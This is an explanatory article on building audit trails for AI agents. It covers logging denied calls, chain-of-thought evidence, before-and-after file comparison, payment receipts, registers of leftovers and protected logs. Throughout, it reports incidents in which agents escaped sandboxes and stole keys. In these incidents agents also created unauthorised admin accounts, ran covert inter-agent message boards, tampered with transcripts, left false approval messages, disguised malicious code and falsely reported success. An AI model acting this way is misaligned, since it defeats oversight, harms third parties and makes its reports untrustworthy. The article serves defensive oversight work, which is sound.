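Recording an attempt only as "failed" can also leave out a change it made. The agent with the impossible spreadsheet task failed to reach the internet on 8 May, but its attempt left a file in OpenAI's shared package repository. OpenAI traces the first known file of this kind to 20 April.

An outcome entry for this attempt could accurately read "denied" or "error" without mentioning the file. The same thing could happen in the project folder. When agent A asks for a copy of the salary file, the file store might create an empty rates_2026.xlsx in the project folder before checking whether the agent may read the original. It would then correctly deny the request but leave the empty file behind.

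The outcome entry therefore needs a second field for whether the call changed anything, with the values "yes", "no" and "unknown". The harness often has to rely on the file store to fill it in. "Unknown" should be the default for any failed call that could have written something, because leftovers in a shared service can affect later runs. OpenAI found that agents sometimes concluded from leftover files that other agents were present.

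### Chain of thought and rejected plans

The seven calls don't show why agent A wanted the salary file, but its chain of thought might. Before call 21, the agent might have written "The budget has a broken link to rates_2026.xlsx, so I'll repair it", which is a plausible part of tidying up. Before call 27, it might have written "I'm not allowed into Salaries, but the March backup may have a copy." The second sentence would show that the agent knew about the restriction, which the calls alone can't establish.

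*Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of how safely models use tools, looks for reasoning that explicitly mentions a risk, followed by a forbidden tool call. The signal is exploratory, works only with models that expose their reasoning, and depends on matching a list of phrases. That combination of reasoning and action was common in July. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task and joined it anyway, partly because they were inclined to help other agents.

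The chain of thought may also contain plans that the agent rejected. Agent A might write "Agent B can open Salaries, so I could ask it for the file" and then drop the idea. A reviewer should not count this as an attempted action, because the agent requested nothing. The idea is still useful to Tomas because another agent might take the same route.

Agents can consider an action far more often than they take it. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and some earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%, but only about 7% of transcripts had known falsified entries. If an organisation treated every such thought as an offence, most of its cases would concern actions the agents never took.

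The opposite mistake is to trust the reasoning text too much. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question and, when the hint changes the model's answer, checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In earlier work, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The models' rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, so even the best one left out a decisive influence about one time in ten. The rates also depend on how the answers are scored. In related work, Young found that three ways of classifying the same answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

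One of Young's results is a good argument for keeping the reasoning anyway. Young used a keyword count and found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained an acknowledgement of the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. An organisation that keeps only an agent's closing summary would lose most of these acknowledgements.

In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) has models play simulated poker, which is a little closer than multiple-choice questions to a task like tidying a folder. Wang examines separately whether a model's decision follows from its reasoning and whether the model then does what it decided. Models did the latter very reliably. When they had to state their decision on a marked line, they acted differently in only 0.7% to 1.8% of cases.

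The first step was much weaker. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 put its chance of winning at 42%, when 16.7% was enough to justify staying in. Under the rule it had just written down, it should have raised, but it only matched the existing bet, saying its hand was "marginal". In one run, the model broke its own rule like this in 13.9% of decisions. Instructing it to apply the rule mechanically reduced this to 6.8%.

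Wang also shows how an auditor could mistakenly find contradictions between what an agent wrote and what it did. When software guessed the decision from the free text, the apparent mismatch with the action rose to between 22% and 26%, largely because the text mentioned several options and the software picked the wrong one. A harness could avoid this by having the agent state its next action in a fixed field before each call. An auditor could then easily compare that field with the actual call, and any mismatch would deserve attention.

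All of these tests used models older than the ones in the July incident, and a model playing poker has no reason to hide its moves from an auditor. Results may also depend on the task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into models' reasoning to see whether they carry through to what follows, and links the text's influence to the task's difficulty. Applying any single rate to an agent at work would be unwise.

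If agent A writes that it knows Salaries is off limits and then opens the backup, the remark is strong evidence that it had noticed the restriction, because the remark is hard to explain otherwise. A reviewer can conclude very little if the agent writes nothing of the sort. In July the agents seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, even while they worked on disguising their actions. Investigators can't count on such openness if later models learn that reviewers read their reasoning.

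Descriptions that an agent writes for other people deserve even less trust. One agent proposed a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The AI agent that reviewed the transcript for Wijk and colleagues did not clearly identify the description as deceptive.

### How much to keep

Writing an entry before each call takes little time. In tests of Aegis, the check and the record together added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. At the median, that adds about a third of a second to agent A's 40 calls, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to produce a single response. The entries also take up little storage, since the run produces 80 short ones, compared with 31 in a log that records only successes.

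The noise is a bigger problem. Aegis wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). At that rate, a company whose agents make 100,000 harmless calls a day would record 1,200 mistaken refusals, and reviewers could easily miss a real attempt to get at the salaries. That is a reason to choose carefully which attempts people review, but not to stop recording them, because a single refusal may look like a mistake until the agent tries another route.

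Reasoning takes up far more space, and reading it is expensive. Wijk and colleagues spent roughly $400,000 worth of AI model credits on their investigation, or around $300 per transcript, although part of that went on analysing the message board. Keeping the text can still be useful. OpenAI went back through the reasoning from earlier training runs and found that cheating had increased over the runs that produced the models involved.

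A fuller record also does more harm if it leaks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log may contain the whole task, the intermediate reasoning, personal data and details of access tokens, which makes it a valuable target. After call 27, agent A's transcript probably contains salary figures that Tomas may have no right to see.

A sensible approach is to keep both entries for every call, with the target and arguments, and to store file contents and reasoning separately under tighter access. If an argument contains a password or a salary, the harness can mask the value and record that it did so. The person responsible for Salaries could then follow all seven calls without opening the transcript.

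## Recording what changed

The entries for agent A's 40 calls record what the agent asked for and what the services replied, but not everything that changed. One of the completed calls ran check_links.py, a script that Tomas keeps in the project folder to find broken links in spreadsheets. Its entry reads "run check_links.py, completed", which doesn't show whether the script altered any files. A single command can rewrite a hundred files, start a build (the process that turns source code into a working program) or send a message, and its entry may give no more detail than this one.

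Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 68% of the reports that involved actual or demonstrated harm and showed how the agent reacted, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. One agent announced "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. People mostly report spectacular failures, so these figures are weak evidence of how often agents go wrong, but they are a good reason not to rely on an agent's own account of what a command did.

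Zhong and colleagues also tested whether a list of the actual changes helps an agent catch damage. They gave the coding agent Claude Code 11 routine jobs, such as formatting code or building a package, in which the command also deleted or overwrote files it should have left alone. On its own, the agent let the damage happen in 10 of them. When YoloFS, a file system that Zhong and colleagues built, showed it a summary of the changes after each command, the agent undid the damage in 8. In the other three, it saw the changes but assumed they were normal. For example, it treated the deletion of a source folder as part of a deployment. Whoever reads the list therefore still has to know what the task was meant to change. The projects were also tiny, with 10 to 41 lines of code, and a large repository would produce a much longer list.

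### Comparing the folder before and after

Tomas can get such a list by comparing the state of the folder before and after the run. Agent A's machine keeps a synchronised copy of the folder for running scripts, and the comparison covers that copy:

1. When the run starts at 16:40, list every path in the folder with a hash of the file's content. There are 200 files.
2. When the run ends at 16:50, make the same list again.
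3. Put every path whose hash differs into a set D, along with any path that appears in only one of the lists.
4. Put every path that the logs record as created, changed, moved or deleted into a set W.
5. Compare D with W.

If h₀(p) is the hash at path p before the run and h₁(p) the hash afterwards, with an empty value where there is no file, then:

D = { p : h₀(p) ≠ h₁(p) }

D \ W = unexplained changes

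W \ D = writes that someone overwrote or undid

The backslash means "in the first set but not in the second". In agent A's run, 10 paths differ (a moved file counts as two, its old path and its new one):

| Changed paths | Number | Record that explains them |
|---|---|---|
| budget_final.xlsx, three sets of minutes moved to the archive, one duplicate photo deleted | 8 | Agent A's tool calls |
| exchange_rates.csv | 1 | Agent B's write in the file store's service log |
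| links.cache | 1 | Host telemetry from agent A's machine |

If W contains only agent A's tool calls, two changes are unexplained. Adding the service log explains exchange_rates.csv, which agent B saved at 16:45 for its nightly budget update. The script check_links.py wrote the other file, links.cache, as a by-product. Synchronisation skips cache files, so the file store never received it, and Tomas can trace it to the script only through host telemetry.

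W \ D also contains one path, file_list.txt. Agent A created this file to keep track of its work and deleted it before finishing, so its log records both steps but the folder shows neither. Most such cases are harmless, but a path can also end up in W \ D because another writer restored the old content over the agent's work.

The comparison also shows that the only call whose outcome was unknown, the move of minutes_july.docx to the archive, succeeded. The file is gone from its old path, and the archive holds a file with the same hash.

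A matching path is fairly weak evidence, because the budget would be in both D and W even if a script had changed row 20 after agent A deleted row 14. A stricter check repeats the logged writes on a copy of the original files and compares the resulting hashes. *Before the First Edit?* (2026), a study of coding agents, hashed every ordinary Python file before and after each action and separately replayed the logged actions from the starting version. This was practical because the agent could only list, search, read and edit existing files. Replay is harder with an agent that can run scripts, since a script may behave differently the second time.

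Hashing 200 files is quick, but hashing a large repository after every call could slow an agent down. *Aegis OS* (2026) is a runtime for coding agents, not the tool-call checker named Aegis in the previous section. It reads each file's metadata, such as size and modification time, instead of its content. This cut one status query from 542 milliseconds to 7.0. Checking only metadata can miss an edit, so an auditor should still have full hashes from the start and end of the run.

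### What the comparison misses

Two snapshots show only the net change between them. If check_links.py had created a file and deleted it a second later, the file wouldn't appear in either list or in agent A's tool calls. More frequent snapshots catch more of these short-lived changes but can still miss some.

The comparison also can't separate writers. Agent B updates budget_final.xlsx on Friday night, so if Tomas took his second snapshot on Saturday morning, the budget would be a single path in D even though two agents had changed it. Snapshots before and after every call help only if nobody else writes in between. *Before the First Edit?* applies the same condition to another of its checks, which looks for agents that ran the same read command just before and just after a possible edit. If the two outputs differ, the file changed in that interval, but the agent's command explains the change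 only if no unlogged writer changed the file in the same interval.

The lists miss some changes. Zhong and colleagues analysed cases of actual or demonstrated harm, and 42% of them reached beyond the project folder. Content hashes also don't cover permissions, so if agent A had opened a file to the whole company, the file would look unchanged unless the list included access rights.

Programs may also keep data outside their code. *Returning to Development States* (2026) interrupted a coding task that depended on a database and had new agents continue it. Agents that received only the code changes recorded in Git, a version-control system, succeeded in 0 of 5 attempts. Agents that received a full snapshot of the machine succeeded in 4 of 5. These are very few attempts, but the cause is clear enough, since the Git record did not contain the database.

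Reading a file doesn't change its content, so call 27, in which agent A opened the backup with the salary file, adds nothing to D.

### Versions, copies, locks and event logs

Version history is the easiest way to tell writers apart because most file stores already keep it. It separates agent A's version 32 from the version that agent B saves that night, and it mainly takes up storage space. But it covers only what the store receives, which in this case excludes links.cache. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git also misses files outside the repository and files the user has set it to ignore, which are often sensitive or very large. Git also keeps its history where an agent may be able to alter it.

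Tomas could instead give each agent its own copy of the folder and merge the copies later. Each copy then has one writer, so a before-and-after comparison works again, but the merge takes effort and can go wrong. *Aegis OS* describes one agent renaming a function while another adds a line that uses the old name. The edits merge cleanly because they don't overlap, but the program breaks. To catch this, its runtime compares the starting version, the live file and the agent's copy, and runs a test before changing the live files. *CoAgent* (2026) notes that some systems, such as production databases and active server clusters, don't allow copies.

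A lock lets only one agent at a time work on a file or folder, which makes the order of changes clear but keeps the others waiting. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with four agents handling customer orders. A lock held for the whole task prevented all conflicts but added an average wait of 112 milliseconds, and 45 milliseconds even when the agents worked on different orders. Locking each call separately caused no wait but allowed about five conflicts per run, because one agent could change an order between another agent's read and write. These tests simulated the agents' planning time. When a real model did the planning, the task-wide lock blocked the other agents for about 700 milliseconds at a time, and a model that takes 30 seconds to respond would block them for far longer.

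Agents can also work without waiting if the system rejects writes based on old information. STORM, the system described in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026), gives an agent a file's version number when it reads the file and requires that number when it writes. If the file has changed since, STORM rejects the write and returns the differences. Every write includes the version number, so an auditor can see which version the agent based it on. However, agents have to repeat work when their writes are rejected. In a test by Mohammadi and colleagues with a real model, a similar method rejected three writes per run with four agents and seven with eight.

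*AgentRoom* (2026) lets agents claim files but otherwise merges simultaneous edits character by character, within two seconds. This saves waiting and rework, but a single line may have two authors, and an auditor would need a record of the individual edits to tell which agent wrote what.

Continuous event logging records file operations as they happen, so it can catch even a file that existed for only a second. YoloFS keeps a journal of the files that the agent creates, changes, deletes or renames, and stores the changes separately from the real files until the user accepts them. If the agent returns to an earlier state, the journal keeps the abandoned changes, whereas some older file systems discard them and lose the evidence of what went wrong. In single-threaded tests, YoloFS stayed within about 2% of the speed of the ordinary file system.

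The larger drawbacks of event logging are that it can be hard to install (YoloFS is an addition to the Linux kernel) and that it produces a lot of data. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) found that a typical action produces tens of kilobytes of raw trace, most of it routine. It describes software that prepares a short report of a command's effects for the person approving it. The software first records the system's background activity and subtracts it, then reports the file changes, the output the user would see and any attempts to use the network.

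Version history with a run identifier on each version would probably be enough for the project folder. Event logging is worth the effort on machines where agents run scripts.

### Receipts for payments and messages

Suppose Tomas had also asked agent A to pay the supplier's second invoice and confirm the payment by email. The folder would look the same whether the agent paid once, twice or not at all. The evidence is with the bank and the mail service, so the audit trail needs a receipt from each, which is the service's own record of the request and what it did in response.

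*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) separates the request an agent sends, the change the service makes and the result the task requires. For the invoice, these are the payment call, the entry in the bank's ledger and a settled debt. A log of requests records only the first. If the agent pays twice, the debt is still settled, so a check of the result alone may find nothing wrong.

An agent is most likely to repeat an action, such as a payment, when a reply goes missing. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on six simulated services over 25,930 runs. When an action had gone through and only the reply was lost, leading models instructed to act exactly once usually checked first, and repeated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the original request was still on its way, the same check found nothing, and these models produced a duplicate in 56% of runs. Across all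 models, the agent reported success in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, so its closing message can't replace a receipt.

Services can prevent most duplicates by accepting an idempotency key, an identifier that the agent attaches to a request so that the service carries it out only once, however often it arrives. When every service in Li's simulation accepted such keys, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. A reviewer can also search for the key in both the harness's log and the bank's. The key has no effect if the service ignores it. In the tests by Sah and colleagues, three operations recognised keys and produced no duplicates. In five workflows without keys or similar protection, repeating the request always produced a duplicate.

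A receipt also has to make clear what it proves. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a reply may confirm only that the service received a request, not that it finished processing it. A search that finds no payment does not rule one out, because the request may still be under way or the list of payments may be out of date. The reply to a repeated request may correctly describe the original payment without showing that it still stands.

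A useful receipt for the invoice would therefore contain the bank's reference number, the idempotency key, the run identifier, the recipient, the amount, the time and whether the payment is pending or settled. The mail service can usually confirm only that it accepted the email, not that the supplier read it. If agent A triggers an automated workflow, the receipt is the new run's number. The reviewer must then look up what that run did, since it can send messages and start other workflows.

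The "effects" field in *Agent Flight Recorder* holds the returned value, the change in state and the external service's response, separately from what the model proposed and what the software ran. The design protects the events it records but explicitly does not guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

### What agents can undo

Researchers have recently tried to make agents' work reversible, mostly with ideas from databases. A database transaction is a group of steps that either all take effect or none do. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies this idea to a whole agent task. If the outcome doesn't meet the required conditions, the system rolls back the intermediate effects or compensates for them.

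Compensation means making up for one action with another, such as refunding a payment. The idea comes from the saga, a 1987 database technique that *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) adapts to agents. *POLAR* (2026) describes two other such systems. SagaLLM (2025) prepares the compensating actions when it plans the work and runs them in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS has a separate agent that undoes actions from a stored list. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

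Undoing changes to local files works well in tests. In *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the agent works on a shadow copy, which the system then accepts or discards as a whole. In 15 trials, discarding the copy took a median of 4.17 milliseconds and left no differences from the original state. Restoring the files with Git left a median of 73 differences, largely because Git did not track the new files, and the task could not resume in any trial. Deleting those files as well let the task resume in 12 of the 15 trials but did not repair changed permissions. The trials covered only five prepared scenarios. In a separate test of 45 workflows where the user approved every action, the system increased the average task time, including waits for approval, from 25.55 to 31.35 seconds.

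Cordon holds messages in an outbox until it has checked the whole task, and its log shows whether each one is pending, released or cancelled. Atomix also holds back irreversible actions, but it carries out reversible ones immediately and, if the task fails, runs compensating actions meant to undo them. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this approach with 500 emails that should not have gone out because the task later failed or changed. With no protection, all 500 went out, and with compensation alone, 400 did. Atomix stopped all of them, as did two older methods that needed more code for each tool. But when the researchers deliberately gave Atomix the wrong label for email, 300 went out, so the protection depends on someone classifying each tool correctly.

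Holding an email back only delays the point after which nobody can undo it. Once the supplier has read it, agent A can send a correction but can't take back the first message. A refund also leaves the original charge in the history, so Li still counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate. Zhu and colleagues add that compensation is a separate action that can also fail. If a task ends with both a payment and an email, the payment may succeed and the email fail, and Atomix can only record which of them went out. An agent can't unread a file either, so YoloFS can ask the user before the agent opens a sensitive one. For the salary figures in the backup, the question would have had to come before call 27.

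By Monday, agent B has updated the budget three more times, so restoring version 31 would bring back Ines's missing row 14 but erase those updates. She should instead copy the row from version 31 into the current file. The audit trail should then show both the deletion and the repair, each under the name of whoever made it.

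## Finding what was left behind

The comparison of the project folder accounted for every changed path there, but agent A also left files outside the folder. In call 27, agent A unpacked the backup into a temporary directory on its own machine to read it. The unpacked copy of the salary file is still there, and the next agent to run on that machine can open it without requesting access to Salaries.

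Some artefacts that outlast a run are the purpose of the task, such as a report the user asked for. The rest are leftovers, which fall into six classes. The middle column of the table gives hypothetical examples for agent A, and the right column gives examples from OpenAI's technical report.

| Class | Possible leftover from agent A's run | Example from OpenAI's report |
|---|---|---|
| Files and notes | The unpacked salary file | Messages to other agents in the package repository |
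| Accounts and credentials | A token that still works | Administrator accounts, and access tokens valid for a year |
| Permissions | A link that lets the supplier open the archive | Network entry points that may have exposed internal systems to the internet |
| Running processes and schedules | A weekly run of check_links.py | A script on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new instructions every five seconds |
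| Cache entries | links.cache, with results that are soon out of date | An agent's own software, stored under the name of a trusted item |
| Copies on outside services | Minutes uploaded to an online PDF converter | Private Hugging Face data in public repositories |

Each class needs its own search, because a list of files won't include an account and a list of accounts won't include a weekly schedule. New cache entries are easy to overlook because software routinely stores copies there to avoid fetching them again. If an agent replaces an entry, other programs that request the trusted item by name may run the agent's software instead. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened in July.

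### From a note to a message board

In a shared environment, an agent may read a note that another agent left behind, even if the run that produced it ended days earlier. It can then use a password from the note, follow an instruction or act on a false statement. In July, agents left passwords, instructions and false statements where others could find them.

OpenAI's message board began with leftovers of this sort. On 12 May, an agent needed a protein database file and reasoned that an agent in another environment might have it, so it wrote the first note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The chain of thought quoted in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) suggests that the agent doubted anyone would answer. The next day, another agent in the same experiment needed the same file.

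Many similar exchanges began without any intention to communicate. OpenAI found that an agent would usually leave a note or file for its own later use. Other agents noticed it and concluded that they could use the same service to work together. An auditor who searched only for messages between agents would have missed the early stage, when the notes looked like scratch files.

By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the repository, partly with information from the board. On 17 June they also exchanged messages on a second copy of the repository. On 26 June they gained administrator access to the first copy and created two administrator accounts within ten minutes. After the alert of 27 June, the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. The agents continued until their activity took the repository down late on 4 July. On 5 July, nine days after agents had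 created the accounts, responders finally found an unauthorised permanent user, along with unauthorised repositories and add-ons that the agents had installed.

OpenAI took the repository offline that day and rebuilt it, which cleared the board as a side effect. On 8 July, agents set up a new board in a different form, so a search for the earlier kind of file would probably have missed it. The model behind these agents had trained while the first board existed. OpenAI believes this training reinforced the model's habit of using improvised channels, which deleting the notes could not undo.

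### Key material from an earlier run

Agents running on a different model can also use what earlier agents left. On 13 July, agents stole the repository's signing key, the secret it uses to sign the access tokens it accepts. On 19 July, in a separate evaluation, agents running on a different internal model found signing-key material in a part of the repository's cache that anyone could read without signing in. Earlier agents had left it there, along with what the later agents needed to use it. The later agents regained administrator access and went on to compromise more of OpenAI's research systems.

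OpenAI points out that these agents did not need a hidden program on the system, because they could use a key to make new tokens whenever they wanted. A search for suspicious processes would have found nothing to stop, and cancelling tokens one by one would not have helped because the agents could make more. In such a case, responders have to replace the key.

OpenAI began stopping the evaluation at 17:37 UTC on 19 July. One administrator account that an agent had created that afternoon survived for another seven hours, until responders deleted it. During the first hours of 20 July, they dealt with three groups of leftovers:

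| Leftover | Number | What responders did |
|---|---|---|
| Pods created by the models | 6 | Terminated them |
| Repositories used for the message board | 311 | Disabled them |
| Administrator accounts created by the models | 22 | Removed them |

A pod is one or more containers that run together in Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing software across many machines. Whether a repository was disabled or removed matters for an investigation, because a disabled repository can keep its contents. The figures cover only what responders acted on, not everything the agents had created, so they cannot be used to calculate what share of the leftovers responders found.

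OpenAI also wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised, and started to rebuild the whole cluster, its database and its storage. Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. Rebuilding takes a lot of work, but it is safer than removing leftovers one at a time when nobody has a complete list of them.

### Accounts left on GitHub

OpenAI's agents met on an internal service, while agents tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, met on the public internet. AISI had deliberately given them internet access for a cybersecurity challenge, which it ran 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

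One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and artefacts, which later agents found and used. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, a Mythos 5 agent published its own GitHub credentials so that agents in other runs could pick them up. Noqta (2026), a smaller outlet, reports that the GPT-5.6 Sol agent reused a GitHub token that another agent had left exposed, then registered accounts with six other services. If so, investigators would need to check those six services as well.

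What an agent leaves behind can mislead as well as help. Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report in which an agent leaves a message for the next AI agent, falsely claiming that a malicious code change has already been approved and only needs to be merged. A later agent could have checked this claim against GitHub's own record of reviews, but it would not have done so if it accepted the message as proof of approval.

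Within an hour of the alert on 28 July, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines involved, but the accounts and messages were still on GitHub. GitHub suspended the account the agent had created, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, and worked with AISI to remove the artefacts and notify the users the agent had dealt with. AISI is also checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour, so it may find artefacts left by earlier evaluations.

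AISI cautions that it saw a small number of events under unusual conditions, so we can't infer from them how often agents reuse leftovers in ordinary work. But the events do show that separate machines are not enough to keep agents apart if they can all write to the same website.

### A register of what agents create

An operator can search more systematically with a register, a list of every object an agent creates. OpenAI's planned changes include stricter isolation and more sensors but no such register, so the case for one rests on what went wrong in July rather than on a test of the idea. It would work like this:

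1. When an agent creates an object, the harness or the service that stores it adds an entry with the object's location, the run, a human owner and an expiry time.
2. When the run ends, software lists what exists in every place where the agent could write, and compares that list with the register.
3. Before deleting a leftover, the operator copies it, along with its creation time, its access rights and the service's log entries about it.
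4. The operator revokes the credentials that the run created or received, and reports any that it found to whoever issued them.
5. The operator notifies every outside service that holds an account or a copy.
6. The operator repeats the search and tests that the old credentials no longer work.

At 16:50 on Friday, the comparison for agent A's run might look like this:

| Object | Owner in the register | Expiry | Still there? | Next step |
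|---|---|---|---|---|
| file_list.txt | Tomas | End of run | No | None, since the agent deleted it |
| Token 88d1 | Tomas | 17:40 | Yes | Revoke it now |
| Supplier's link to the archive | Tomas | 9 October | Yes | Ask Tomas whether he wants it |
| Minutes at the PDF converter | Tomas | End of run | Unknown | Ask the converter's operator to delete them |
| links.cache | None | None | Yes | Trace it to the script |
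| Weekly run of check_links.py | None | None | Yes | Suspend it and ask Tomas |
| Unpacked salary file | None | None | Yes | Block access and tell the person responsible for Salaries |

The link's owner has to be a person, because by Monday the agent's run will have ended and can't be asked about it. An expiry time means someone has to decide whether to extend access. Without one, the supplier could still have access to the archive next year because nobody remembered to withdraw it.

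The three objects without an owner deserve attention first. In OpenAI's case, a check like this could have exposed the two administrator accounts of 26 June well before 5 July, because no person had asked for them.

The check is even simpler where agents only need to read, because the register should be empty. OpenAI's agents only needed to install packages from the repository, so any file they wrote to it was unexpected, including the one from 20 April. Cached packages are an exception, since installing software normally adds them. The operator can compare each cached package's hash with the one its original publisher gives. A mismatch would show that the package had been replaced.

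An end-of-run check is harder when runs overlap. If agent B is still working when agent A finishes, agent B's temporary files will appear in the list, and only the run identifier shows that agent B may still need them. When hundreds of agents work around the clock, some are almost always running, so the operator also needs to search the whole environment regularly, perhaps every hour, for objects that are unregistered or past their expiry.

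An agent may have found passwords or tokens that belong to other people, as OpenAI's agents did. The operator can cancel the agent's own token but usually can't cancel other people's credentials, which is why OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 20 July.

The operator should send each outside service a notice listing the account name, the location and creation time of each object, and any credential used. The operator should also ask the service to keep its access logs, because they may show who else downloaded a copy, information the register doesn't contain.

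This kind of clean-up is easy to leave unfinished. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated research workload used other people's tokens to create a repository and two small applications on Hugging Face. OpenAI describes how they were created but does not say whether anyone has removed them. The owners of the accounts those tokens belonged to may not have known where the additions came from.

### Quick clean-up and evidence

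Deleting a leftover quickly prevents other agents from using it, but it can also destroy the best evidence of who made it. On 20 July, files from an account at another company, which OpenAI does not name, helped connect OpenAI's agents with the break-in at Hugging Face. Agents had used the account from 9 to 13 July to store credentials and other material. OpenAI had begun a controlled process to preserve and remove the public files there. If responders had emptied the account without preserving the files, they would have lost the credentials that Hugging Face recognised as stolen, which were one of the links between the two investigations.

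The response of 5 July followed a reasonable order, given the pressure. OpenAI took the compromised repository offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials before starting a rebuilt version. The leaders responsible for the response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time, and OpenAI cleared it. Because the storage had been preserved, OpenAI could presumably still study the board.

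The opposite risk is leaving everything in place during a slow investigation. The key material of 19 July remained usable because nobody had found it, but it would also have remained usable if someone had kept it in the cache as evidence.

In most cases, the operator can avoid the choice by making a leftover unusable before deciding whether to delete it:

| Leftover | Immediate step | What it keeps |
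|---|---|---|
| Account | Suspend it | Its settings and history |
| Token or key | Revoke or replace it | The record of where it was used |
| Repository or folder | Disable access | The contents and dates |
| Running process | Isolate the machine and copy its memory, then stop the process | Data that exists only while the process runs |
| Public copy of private data | Ask the host to hide it and keep a sealed copy | The contents and the host's access logs |

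Running processes are the hardest case because copying a machine's memory takes time. If the process is deleting files, the operator may have to stop it at once and lose what was in memory. OpenAI doesn't say whether it copied the contents of the six pods before terminating them.

Material on public services should be copied early because an agent can change it. During AISI's tests, when someone publicly challenged the agent's malicious code change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A copy made that evening would have contained only the edited version, unless GitHub supplied the edit history.

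The preserved copies are a hazard because they may contain working keys, private data or instructions to other agents. If Tomas saved the unpacked salary file as evidence in the project folder, he would make the problem worse. The copies belong where no working agent can read them, and the operator should replace any keys in them even if the copies seem safe.

### Objects missing from the register

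A register contains only what some piece of software detected an agent creating. The script check_links.py created both links.cache and the weekly schedule, and a call that looked like a simple read also unpacked the backup. The harness received no separate request to create any of the three.

The same limit applied to most of the important things agents left behind at OpenAI. Agents created accounts and repositories with administrator rights they were not supposed to have, and files on outside services under other people's names. A register kept by the harness would have missed many of these. A register that also drew on the repository's own log would have included more, but it would not have shown which run was responsible, because the runs shared a credential. No log at OpenAI could have covered everything its agents did inside Hugging Face.

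Changes to existing objects are another gap. If agent A adds a misleading sentence to a document that Tomas wrote, it creates no new object, but a later agent may act on the sentence. Finding the sentence requires comparing versions of the document, as in the previous section.

Some leftovers also disappear before the end-of-run check. OpenAI's timeline for 19 July shows that pods and storage volumes created by agents were deleted at 17:11. Responders only began stopping the runs 26 minutes later, so the agents had probably deleted the objects themselves. A list made at the end of the run would have omitted these objects, but a register fed by the cluster's log would have kept their entries.

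The register should therefore be only one starting point for the search. The operator can also use network telemetry to list every service the agent's machine contacted, and can add every service that accepted a credential the agent held. The operator can then query each of these services for objects created during the run. This will find more than the register alone, but it may miss services the agent reached through somebody else's machine.

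Even a careful search needs repeating. OpenAI's staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all workloads using the affected model family. On 29 July they found and shut down another version from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic. Tomas could have the same problem on a small scale. If he deletes links.cache on Friday but overlooks the weekly schedule, check_links.py will recreate the file on Monday.

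## Protecting the record from alteration

If the harness had kept its log in the project folder, where agent A had permission to delete files, agent A might have mistaken the log for clutter and deleted it along with the duplicate photo. An agent could also have edited the log to hide the deletion of row 14. The operator should therefore store the log where agents can't reach it, and make sure that any change made by anyone else is recorded.

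### Separate storage

The log store should run on a different machine from the agents, under different accounts. The agent's side gets a credential that lets it add entries but not read, edit or delete them. The log store should also number the entries and record when each one arrives, because an agent that controls its own machine may also control the clock.

Agent A is banned from reading old entries because it has no use for them and they may contain salary figures or passwords from other runs. It could also learn from them which actions attract a reviewer's attention.

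*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) describes a monitoring system in which agents send events to an isolated store but cannot access what is already there. A malicious agent can still try to leave a clean-looking trace, but it can't change events it has already sent. The paper assumes that attackers cannot tamper with the traces, so it provides no evidence of how well this separation withstands attack.

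If the harness writes the entries and runs on a machine that agent A can take over, agent A can send false entries and the log store will accept them. Sharif's draft lets agents with the two lowest identity grades record their own actions. For grades L2 and above, it recommends an independent component, such as a gateway, that signs the records with its own key.

Schneier and Kelsey reached a similar view in the late 1990s in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. A machine with a constant, reliable connection to a trusted one can just send each entry there as it is created. They designed their more elaborate method for machines that are often offline, such as electronic wallets. A harness is normally online, so there is little reason to delay sending its entries.

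Separation doesn't protect the log from whoever administers the log store. If that person works for Tomas, Ines may want a way to check the log herself.

### Hash chains

In a hash chain, the hash of each record also depends on the record before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ r(i))

Here H is the hash function, r(i) is record number i, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The starting value h(0) is fixed, for example as a row of zeros. Because each hash is used to compute the next, the latest hash depends on every record so far.

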